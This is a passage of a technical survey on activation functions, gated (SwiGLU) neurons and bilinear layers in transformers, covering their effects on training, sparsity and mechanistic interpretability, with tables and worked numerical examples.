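| SwiGLU | 2.19 | 3.22 | 57.5% |
| PolyReLU | 2.17 | 3.18 | 58.2% |
| PolyNorm | 2.17 | 3.17 | 58.7% |

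In a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, PolyNorm also had a lower average validation loss than SwiGLU (2.39 versus 2.41) and did better on seven of nine tests.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model capturing higher-order interactions in the data, but a lower loss alone can't establish that. To find out what had changed inside the models, they measured the effective rank of the feedforward weight matrices. This is again the exponential of an entropy, here the entropy of the matrix's singular values. It was higher with both PolyCom functions than with ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU. The SwiGLU matrices have a different shape, which could explain part of the difference for SwiGLU, but the ReLU and GELU matrices have the same shape as the PolyCom ones.

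The hidden states of different layers were also less similar with PolyNorm than with SwiGLU, especially in the deeper layers. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers duplicate each other less. It could also mean that each layer adds a larger vector to the residual stream, regardless of the features in it. Both measurements suggest that PolyCom changes how a model uses its weights and layers, but neither identifies individual features.

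### How much nonlinearity does a trained model need?

If a trained feedforward layer is nearly linear on ordinary text, the details of its activation function may matter little on such text. Balogh (2026) tested this in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* by fitting the best linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh then replaced the layer with that map and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. The table shows the results of replacing one layer at a time.

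| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The untested layer of GPT-2 Medium is the first, and Balogh describes replacing it as catastrophic. All six models use GELU, so the activation function alone doesn't determine how much nonlinearity a model relies on. Balogh suspects the difference between the two families comes partly from Pythia's attention and feedforward layers running in parallel instead of one after the other.

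Replacing a layer with a linear approximation might barely affect performance because the layer is nearly linear, or because the layer adds only a small vector to the residual stream. In the second case, even a poor approximation will do little harm. Comparing the replacement with deleting the layer would distinguish these explanations.

The effect also varies widely between tokens, which averages don't show. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the loss by 0.003 for the median token but by 0.45 or more for the worst 5%. Balogh trained a simple classifier for each layer to choose between the linear map and the original layer for each token. On average, the classifiers sent 40% of tokens to the linear map, and in four layers the perplexity was slightly lower than the original model's.

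Whether a token needs the nonlinearity seems to depend on its context, not on the token itself. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map did badly in one set of Wikipedia articles, but how badly it did on each one had almost no correlation (0.04) with how badly it did on the same token in other articles. A feature that depends on a rare combination of signals could therefore need the nonlinearity even in a layer that looks almost linear on average.

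The damage also compounds when several layers are replaced. Replacing twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. Balogh then replaced only four layers and trained the rest of the model on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on such text by 10.2%, and by 13.5% with further training. Training the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the purely linear layers were slightly worse than the ones they replaced, although Balogh concludes that the original nonlinear layers were harming the model. Only a version that could mix the linear and nonlinear paths did better than the unmodified model, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. All the linearised models also became much worse on LAMBADA, the last-word test.

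### Letting training choose the function

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and learned the activation function as well as the weights. They replaced GELU with a flexible curve made of short straight segments, and in some models they also replaced the softmax in attention. They trained the weights on one part of the data and the curve on another, with several models sharing the same curve so that it wouldn't suit only one set of weights. They then fixed the curve and trained new models with it.

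The functions learned for one algorithmic task helped a great deal on that task but rarely on others. Those learned for memorising number pairs raised accuracy on that task by 43 percentage points after a fixed number of steps, but lowered accuracy on copying a sequence by 15 points.

The differences were much smaller for language. The next table gives next-token accuracy for two-layer models trained on TinyStories.

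| Feedforward nonlinearity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| Tanh | 61.2% |
| ReLU | 63.5% |
| Squared ReLU | 63.6% |
| GELU | 63.7% |
| SwiGLU | 63.7% |
| Learned curve | 64.4% |

Using a feedforward nonlinearity improved results by about four percentage points, and the common choices were within 0.2 points of one another. The model without one still had nonlinear attention. These models are tiny, and Teney and colleagues point out that the differences may vanish with more data.

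Unlike GELU, the learned curve resembles a short burst of a sine wave, so a neuron's output rises and falls several times as its pre-activation grows. Such a neuron's weights would presumably be very hard to read with Oskin's method, yet the model predicts text slightly better than one with GELU. Similar performance on language is therefore weak evidence that two models compute their features in similar ways. When Teney and colleagues started the search from GELU instead of from zero, the curve stayed close to GELU, and its performance usually fell between that of GELU and that of the curve learned from zero.

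### Why pre-activations turn negative

Oskin found that about 60% of the pre-activations in trained GELU models were below −0.75. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trace such negative values to the start of training. Take one ReLU neuron with a positive pre-activation $p$, an output weight $v$ and a target $y$. The loss is $\tfrac12(vp-y)^2$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is

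$$v(vp - y) = v^2p - vy$$

Before training, $v$ is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the target, so the second term averages to zero. The first term is always positive, so gradient descent lowers $p$ on average. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and less noise means a lower loss. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient, so nothing pushes the pre-activation back up.

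Each weight changes in proportion to its input times the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's pre-activation. Inputs from an earlier ReLU are never negative, so if the slope is positive on average, the weights drift downwards and make later pre-activations more negative. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that the average slope is positive for ReLU networks of any depth, but only at the start of training. In experiments, they saw the same drift with GELU and Swish, even on random data.

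The argument about weights doesn't transfer directly to a transformer, because the up-projection reads the normalised residual stream, which contains negative numbers. The pressure on the pre-activations could still act through a bias or any direction that is almost always active. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters, 89% of pre-activations ended up negative with both ReLU and GELU. The share was between 60% and 80% in most of the image models. It was only about 43% in a ResNet, whose batch normalisation subtracts the mean and so counteracts the drift.

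These neurons are nearly off with GELU, and replacing GELU with ReLU turns them off completely. Shvetsov and colleagues made this replacement in three trained image classifiers, then trained each for one more epoch.

| Model | Accuracy with GELU | Accuracy with ReLU | Zeros with GELU | Zeros with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 51.5% | 51.6% | 2.6% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 93.1% | 8.0% | 57.8% |
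| MaxViT-Tiny, a vision transformer | 70.3% | 70.2% | 1.5% | 74.0% |

With a ReLU variant that adds noise during training, 55.5% of the ResNet's activations were zero and its accuracy was 92.3%. The share of negative pre-activations changed little in these conversions, so the models had mostly kept their division into active and inactive neurons. Counting zeros alone would still suggest that MaxViT had changed completely.

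They didn't convert a language model, where GELU's small negative outputs may matter more, as Kong and colleagues argue. They did train GPT models that kept only the largest GELU activations, and the loss barely changed until about 91% of the activations were zero. Such a layer can still use more than 9% of its dimensions, because different tokens can activate different neurons. For example, if each token activates exactly one of four neurons, and all four are equally common, 75% of the activations are zero but the participation ratio is 3.

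## How do gated neurons differ from ordinary ones?

Unlike an ordinary neuron, a SwiGLU neuron has two read directions, and its activation $a$ is a product:

$$a = \text{Swish}(g)\,u, \qquad g = x \cdot w, \qquad u = x \cdot v$$

The vector $w$ holds the gate weights, $v$ holds the linear input weights, and $o$ is the neuron's write direction. Each of $g$ and $u$ can be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

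| Gate $g$ | Linear input $u$ | Activation $a$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | Adds a lot of $o$ |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | Subtracts a lot of $o$ |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Subtracts a little of $o$ |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Adds a little of $o$ |

Suppose the gate responds to French text, and the linear input is positive for numbers and negative for words. The neuron then adds $o$ at numbers in French text and subtracts it at French words. Ranking passages by the size of the activation mixes the two, although they have opposite effects on the model. Looking only at positive activations leaves out the French words, but the remaining activations can still come from different kinds of text. A number in French text with $g=3$ and $u=1$ gives 2.86, while a word in slightly un-French text with $g=-1$ and $u=-10$ gives 2.69.

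Some gated neurons in trained models respond to different inputs with opposite signs. The appendix of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B whose strongest positive activations are on the English word "it" and whose strongest negative ones are on Russian nouns and pronouns. The two signs can also correspond to more closely related inputs. A neuron in layer 29 responds just before forms of the verb "to be", with a positive sign for some forms and a negative sign for others. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) introduces a tool for studying gated neurons that takes all four sign combinations into account, because in some cases they have quite different functions.

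### Six kinds of gated neuron

Gated neurons can also be classified without running the model, by comparing what they read with what they write. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, do this using the cosines of the angles between each neuron's three weight vectors. The sign of $\cos(v,o)$ determines whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the direction that its linear input reads. The sign of $\cos(w,o)$ doesn't matter, because reversing both $v$ and $o$ flips it without changing the neuron's output.

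They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below -0.5. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, calculated from their counts.

| Class | $\cos(v,o)$ | $\lvert\cos(w,o)\rvert$ | Effect with the gate open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Adds more of the direction it reads | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Small | Strengthens $v$'s direction if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
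| Depletion | Negative | Large | Removes the direction it reads | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Negative | Small | Weakens $v$'s direction if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on $u$ | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Small | Writes something unlike either input | 54.6% |

For example, suppose the gate's pre-activation is 1, so Swish outputs 0.73, and the residual stream has a component of 2 along $v$. If $o$ equals $v$, the neuron raises that component to 3.46. If $o$ is the opposite of $v$, the neuron lowers it to 0.54. If the component were −2, the same two neurons would change it to −3.46 and −0.54, so the first neuron amplifies the component and the second shrinks it, whatever its sign.

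The 0.5 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is far above what chance would produce. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Many neurons in the last class lean towards enrichment or depletion without reaching the threshold.

Gerstner and Schütze examined twelve models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Gemma uses GEGLU and the others use SwiGLU. In all twelve, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the median of $\cos(v,o)$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the final ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they read. This share rises to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few such neurons in late layers are more often depletion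 or proportional change neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add related information about a concept and the late ones remove information that the next prediction doesn't need, though they hadn't yet tested this by removing the neurons. Most enrichment neurons don't just repeat their input, since $\cos(v,o)$ is rarely close to 1. For instance, one in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Egypt" and promotes the ending "ian", as in "Egyptian".

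### Two checks for one concept

In most gated neurons, $w$ and $v$ are almost perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found that many of these neurons still use both directions to detect the same concept. If $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, a concept in the direction $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A neuron that used $(1,0)$ for both would respond strongly to half of the plane. With perpendicular directions, the neuron responds strongly and positively only in the quadrant around the concept, so it is more selective.

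This works because the gate is asymmetric. The SwiGLU neuron's activation is 0.73 at $(1,1)$ but 0.27 in the opposite quadrant, at $(-1,-1)$, while a bilinear neuron's activation would be 1 at both points. At $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$, the SwiGLU activations are 8.57 and 0.43, so the unwanted response becomes relatively weaker further from the origin.

In four of six neurons studied in OLMo-7B, the largest positive activation was five to six times the size of the largest negative one, and the larger side was often easier to interpret. The clearest effect of a fifth neuron came from its negative activations, which promoted "when" in contexts that called for an expression such as "at once". All six neurons were in the last few layers and were chosen partly for being easy to interpret, so typical neurons may be harder to interpret.

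The weights alone don't always determine whether a neuron adds or removes a concept, even when all three vectors point along nearly the same line. By its weights, the sixth neuron is a depletion neuron for the word "again". But when "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once", the neuron's gate was slightly negative and its linear input was positive. Their product was negative, and since $o$ points away from "again", adding a negative multiple of $o$ made "again" more likely. With a ReLU gate, the neuron would have had no effect in those cases.

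Gerstner and Schütze contrast their results with earlier work on ungated models. In GPT-2, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers. In OPT, some early neurons detect particular tokens and then suppress them. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. They may be right, and their results are strikingly consistent across twelve gated models from six families. But those models are also newer than GPT-2 and OPT and differ from them in training data and other parts of the architecture, so gating is only one possible cause.

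### Are gated neurons harder to read?

Gated neurons give an interpreter a second read direction and a second sign to track, but they still do surprisingly well compared with the sparse dictionaries that researchers train to replace them. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as an SAE feature and ran the SAEBench tests on neurons, SAEs and transcoders. They also tested the neurons with only the ten largest activations kept for each token.

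The table covers a middle layer from each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both use gated neurons. For the description score, GPT-4o describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can recognise properties such as sentiment from a few features. Ye and colleagues had no transcoder for the Llama model.

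| Measure | Model | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description score | Gemma | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| | Llama | 0.82 | – | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Probing accuracy | Gemma | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Llama | 0.88 | – | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained | Gemma | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| | Llama | 0.59 | – | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

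Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer only a limited advantage. The scores support that, but partly because the tests don't discriminate well. A network with random weights scores close to the trained ones on both description and probing. By their account, 2 of the 14 passages in the description test activate the feature, so answering "no" every time would score 0.86, more than any method achieved.

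Keeping only the ten strongest neurons makes a layer easier to describe mainly because it discards most of the variance in its output. These neurons look almost as easy to describe as SAE features, but they explain only 16% of the variance in Gemma's layer output and 24% in Llama's. The Gemma SAE explains 70%, using roughly 100 features per token.

One author also judged 50 random features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B without knowing their source, using the ten passages that activated each feature most. The author found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons (18 when only the ten strongest activations counted), 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's higher count came mostly from features that respond to surface patterns such as punctuation or a particular word. The counts for features that respond to broader concepts ranged from 8 to 11.

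Ye and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when its activation was positive, so these results describe only half of each gated neuron. Their comparison of write directions has the same problem. They found that 41% of neurons had no transcoder feature with a similar write direction, and that 66% of transcoder features had no similar neuron. But a gated neuron with a negative activation writes in the direction $-o$. A transcoder feature pointing along $-o$ could match that half of the neuron perfectly, yet they would not have counted it as similar.

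The study doesn't isolate the effect of gating either. It includes two ungated models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, but they are much smaller than the gated ones and were trained differently. A separate test on seven sizes of Pythia, all ungated, gave probing accuracies between 0.80 and 0.87, about the same as the gated models. These results don't suggest that gating lowers accuracy, but models with random weights also score 0.80 to 0.84.

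### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, which is a different matter from how easy each neuron is to describe. The task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced everything outside it with its average activation and computed

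$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does the whole job. They also averaged the circuit itself and kept the rest, which should bring the same score down to 0.

About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits built from SAE features needed about as many, and the results were similar for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Earlier work found neuron circuits much less sparse for two reasons. It used the coordinates of the layer's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the hidden activations, and this alone made circuits about 100 times as large. It also estimated each component's contribution with a noisier method. The less noisy method halves the gradient wherever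 the layer multiplies two projections, to correct for the doubling described earlier.

They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons, and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

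That neuron contributes to the circuit through a negative activation, as do 13 of the 23. A method limited to positive activations would have missed more than half of the circuit. Oskin found a similar pattern in two other gated models.

Arora and colleagues say that their circuits, though small, still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The automatic descriptions of neurons can also mislead. For one of the most important neurons for agreement, the description mentions the token "podem" on the positive side and "direct references to objects or concepts" on the negative side. The researchers had to read the examples to see that its negative activations pick out plural subjects in English.

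Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features without making neuron circuits less sparse. This is a guess because every model in the study is gated, and an ungated model might need the same 200 neurons or ten times as many.

### Why gating speeds up training

Gating's effect on training is better understood. Lyu and colleagues explain it with the *neural tangent kernel*, a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how similar their gradients are. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also changes the output for the other. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the error along the kernel's $i$-th eigenvector by

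$$1 - \eta\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits how big $\eta$ can be, and the smallest determines how slowly the last errors disappear. Their ratio is the *condition number*, and training is fastest when it is close to 1.

For wide two-layer networks, they show that gating multiplies each entry of the kernel by the similarity of the two inputs:

$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{d}$$

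If two examples have a gradient similarity of 0.5 and an input similarity of 0.2, gating reduces the gradient similarity to 0.1.

| | Kernel | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Error left after one step ($\eta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3 | 50% |
| Gated | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.2 | 10% |

The second column gives the diagonal and off-diagonal entries. The gated network learns faster here because the two examples interfere with each other less. For $n$ random Gaussian inputs, Lyu and colleagues prove that switching from ReLU to ReGLU lowers the condition number from order $n/d$ to order $n/d^2$. They also measured lower condition numbers after adding gates to GPT-2 and an image transformer.

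The theory also predicts that, at the same small learning rate, the ungated network will improve faster at first and fall behind later, because the ungated kernel has the larger top eigenvalue. The loss curves of small networks crossed in this way on synthetic data and handwritten digits, although the effect faded at higher learning rates.

Faster training doesn't imply different features. The theory can't be used to test whether the features differ, because it treats the network as so wide that its features barely change during training. The gap between training and test loss is more relevant. At equal training loss, this gap was nearly the same for gated and ungated models, in two kinds of image model and in GPT-2 trained on web text. Lyu and colleagues therefore see gating as mainly an aid to optimisation.

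Some evidence suggests that gating can also help a network learn more from the same data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained small networks on synthetic data made up of clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. The ReGLU and SwiGLU networks needed fewer examples than the ReLU and GELU ones. A gated neuron suits such data because its gate can pick out the cluster while its linear input measures the direction that matters there. Language might have some of this structure, but the GPT-2 comparison shows no sign of a similar benefit.

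### Must the gate keep growing?

For large inputs, Swish grows without limit. To find out whether a model needs this, Ge, Yang and Nie, in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced Swish with a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero:

$$\phi(g) = c_0 \tanh(g)\,\text{sech}(g), \qquad \text{sech}(g) = \frac{1}{\cosh(g)}$$

The constant $c_0$ makes the gate's typical output at the start of training match that of Swish. In their larger models $c_0$ is 0.70, so the gate peaks at 0.35 when $g$ is 0.88. When $g$ is 3, the gate falls to 0.07, while Swish gives 2.86. They call the layer MemGLU.

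The experiment compared MemGLU and SwiGLU in pairs of language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, using three random seeds and giving both models in a pair the same initial weights and data order. At the smaller size, MemGLU's average loss was 5.720 and SwiGLU's was 5.727. At the larger size, the losses were 3.558 and 3.554. These differences are about 0.1%, but SwiGLU had the lower loss with all three seeds at the larger size, and the experiment can't show whether its lead would grow in larger models. Setting $c_0$ to 1 in the small models improved MemGLU's loss to 5.697, so the gate's scale mattered more than its tail.

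Besides changing the tail, MemGLU makes the gate odd, so gate inputs of −1 and 1 have equal and opposite effects. The gate is also almost linear near zero, so the layer is nearly bilinear for small gate inputs. The result therefore suggests that, at least in very small models, a gated layer needs neither an unbounded gate nor one that closes for negative inputs.

The trained models differed in how much of their activation came from large gate inputs. In the larger SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they produced 55% of the squared activations. In MemGLU, 4% of gate inputs were above 0.88, and they produced 9% of the squared activations. Ge, Yang and Nie then changed the trained SwiGLU models' gates for inputs above 0.88, without retraining.

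| Change above $g = 0.88$ | Loss increase, 9M | Loss increase, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate at 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Let it decay smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Set it to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Even the mildest change worsened the larger models' performance nearly 30 times as much as training them without the tail from the start. So a model can come to depend on a part of its activation function that it never needed. The swaps in trained models described earlier therefore show what a particular set of weights relies on, but may reveal little about what the model would have learned with another function. This experiment doesn't show that either, because Ge, Yang and Nie measured how the models used their gates and didn't compare the models' features.

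### What a matched model would settle

The two signs of a gated neuron follow from its formula, so any method for interpreting such neurons has to account for them. The twelve-model survey and the circuit studies provide good evidence of how trained gated models use their neurons. None of this establishes whether gating causes the shift from enrichment to depletion, makes circuits smaller or makes neurons harder to describe. Testing each of those claims requires a comparison with an ungated model of the same size, trained in the same way on the same data.

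Part of that work would be quick. Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines in less than a minute per model, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg have already trained pairs of models with squared ReLU and SwiGLU at six sizes. If the ungated models in those pairs also moved from enrichment to depletion, gating could hardly be the reason. Readability would be harder to compare fairly, because a gated neuron needs separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations, and researchers would have to decide whether to score it as one neuron or two.

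## What can be read from the weights of a purely multiplicative layer?

A bilinear layer's weights alone determine how each pair of input directions affects each output. In a SwiGLU layer, this also depends on the nonlinear gate. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, worked out this description and suggested, without experiments, that bilinear layers could make whole language models easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the idea into a practical method and tested it on image classifiers and small language models.

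### From neurons to an interaction matrix

As before, neuron $i$ has read directions $w_i$ and $v_i$ and write direction $o_i$. Multiplying out its two projections gives

$$(x \cdot w_i)(x \cdot v_i) = \sum_{j,k} w_{ij}\,v_{ik}\; x_j x_k$$

The neuron's activation is therefore a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, with coefficients $w_{ij}v_{ik}$. These coefficients have three indices, one for the neuron and two for the inputs, so they form a three-dimensional array, or *third-order tensor*. For a bilinear layer of the size Shazeer trained, this tensor has 1.2 billion entries, computed from about 3 million weights.

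Nobody could read such a box directly, so Pearce and colleagues pick one output direction $u$ at a time, for example the direction that raises the logit of a particular token. The amount that the layer writes along $u$ is

$$u \cdot \text{FFN}(x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_i (u \cdot o_i)\, w_i v_i^\top$$

The matrix $Q$ is the *interaction matrix* for $u$. Its entry $Q_{jk}$ is the coefficient of $x_j x_k$. Since $x_j x_k$ and $x_k x_j$ are the same number, the output depends only on the sum $Q_{jk} + Q_{kj}$, so replacing $Q$ with its symmetric part, $S = \tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$, doesn't change the output.

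A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$, which we can take to have length one. In terms of these,

$$u \cdot \text{FFN}(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by the term's eigenvalue. The terms don't interact, and the $k$ terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best rank-$k$ approximation to $S$. The same decomposition works for a layer with biases if the input has an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

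The argument fails for SwiGLU because it applies SiLU to only one of its two projections. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, calls this a broken exchange symmetry. With a gate input of 3 and a linear input of −1, a SwiGLU neuron outputs −2.86. Swapping the inputs changes the output to −0.81, while a bilinear neuron outputs −3 in either order.

*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes how a ReLU layer applies a different linear map in each region of its input space, so no single matrix covers every input. Sharkey notes that in a bilinear layer, a feature's effect is a sum of its interactions with itself and with each other feature. But the ReLU neuron $\max(0,\, a+b+c-2)$ detects three signals at once, which no sum over pairs can do. This also limits the bilinear layer, which needs a second layer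 to detect the same thing.

### Two examples by hand

Take a single neuron with read directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which computes $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$. Its interaction matrix and the symmetric part are

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the eigenvectors are the $x_1$ and $x_2$ axes. The neuron really computes $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, and two squaring neurons with opposite write directions would do exactly the same. In fact every bilinear neuron is a difference of two squares:

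$$(x \cdot w)(x \cdot v) = \tfrac14\big(x \cdot (w+v)\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big(x \cdot (w-v)\big)^2$$

The two versions look different neuron by neuron, but their symmetric parts are identical. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a measure of similarity between whole networks (discussed later).

The second example is the product $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the signal for French text and $x_2$ the signal for a number. Now

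$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

| Signals $(x_1, x_2)$ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvectors represent "French plus number" and "French minus number". Neither is a feature in any useful sense, and the two terms have to be read together, because someone who looked only at the positive term would think that French text alone has an effect. Eigenvectors are also perpendicular by construction, while features in superposition overlap, so an eigenvector may well mix several features even when the layer is computing something simple. If two eigenvalues are equal, as in $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the eigenvectors aren't unique.

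### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with a single bilinear layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. For each class, they computed the interaction matrix for the direction that raises that class's score, then mapped the matrix's eigenvectors to pixels so that they could be viewed as images.

For each digit, most of the 512 eigenvalues were close to zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues showed the top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two showed the bottom part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret but mostly showed strokes that a 5 shouldn't have. For clothes, the eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between the legs of trousers.

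Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The pictures were also similar from one training run to the next, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector. The neurons of separately trained language models match far less closely, though a digit classifier with one layer has much less room to vary. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 even between the top eigenvectors of a network with 300 dimensions and one with 30.

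The eigenvectors look like digits partly because the researchers added random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise at the input of every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Noise may not simplify the interaction matrices, however. The later paper's main text reports fewer important eigenvalues with more noise, but its appendix reports that noise increases their number and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it.

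This result complicates the comparison of activation functions. The networks had the same nonlinearity and task, yet noise alone visibly changed the patterns they detected. Two models with different activation functions could differ just as much because one required a different training recipe.

#### A hidden rule

One test used an interpretability challenge with a known answer. The task was to find the hidden rule behind a classifier that labelled digits "true" or "false". The rule was to label an image "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Other researchers had already recovered this rule from the original network, using several methods, the dataset and a hint.

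Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target picture. The picture's negative counts too, because projections of −1 and 1 have the same square. The result is impressive, but the rule suits a squared projection almost perfectly, and the researchers knew the rule in advance. Their method also doesn't work on the original network. The bilinear network needed biases to set the threshold between "true" and "false", and without them it learned patterns that didn't generalise.

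They also used the eigenvectors to fool the digit classifier. Adding the eigenvector for a 3 to an image would also activate eigenvectors for other digits, because they overlap. They therefore computed a mask that activates one chosen eigenvector without activating the others in a selected set. The masks lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did and shifted the classifier's answers towards the chosen digit. For a network trained without noise, they built masks from the overfitted pixels at the edge of the image. Making the masks took no training and no runs of the model, so the eigenvectors describe something that the classifier uses.

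### Negation in children's stories

Unlike a digit classifier, which has ten obvious output directions, a layer in the middle of a language model has none. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of a language model's feedforward layers and used the autoencoders' features as directions. If $S$ is the symmetric interaction matrix for an output feature, and $d_p$ and $d_q$ are the directions of input features $p$ and $q$, then $d_p^\top S\, d_q$ measures how strongly the two input features combine to activate the output feature.

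The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Two output features in layer 4 respond to words such as "not" and "never". The first promotes "good" and "safe", the second promotes "bad" and "hurt", and their directions are almost exactly opposite (cosine −0.975). The first feature becomes active when a negation occurs together with features that would otherwise promote words like "bad", while either input alone has little effect.

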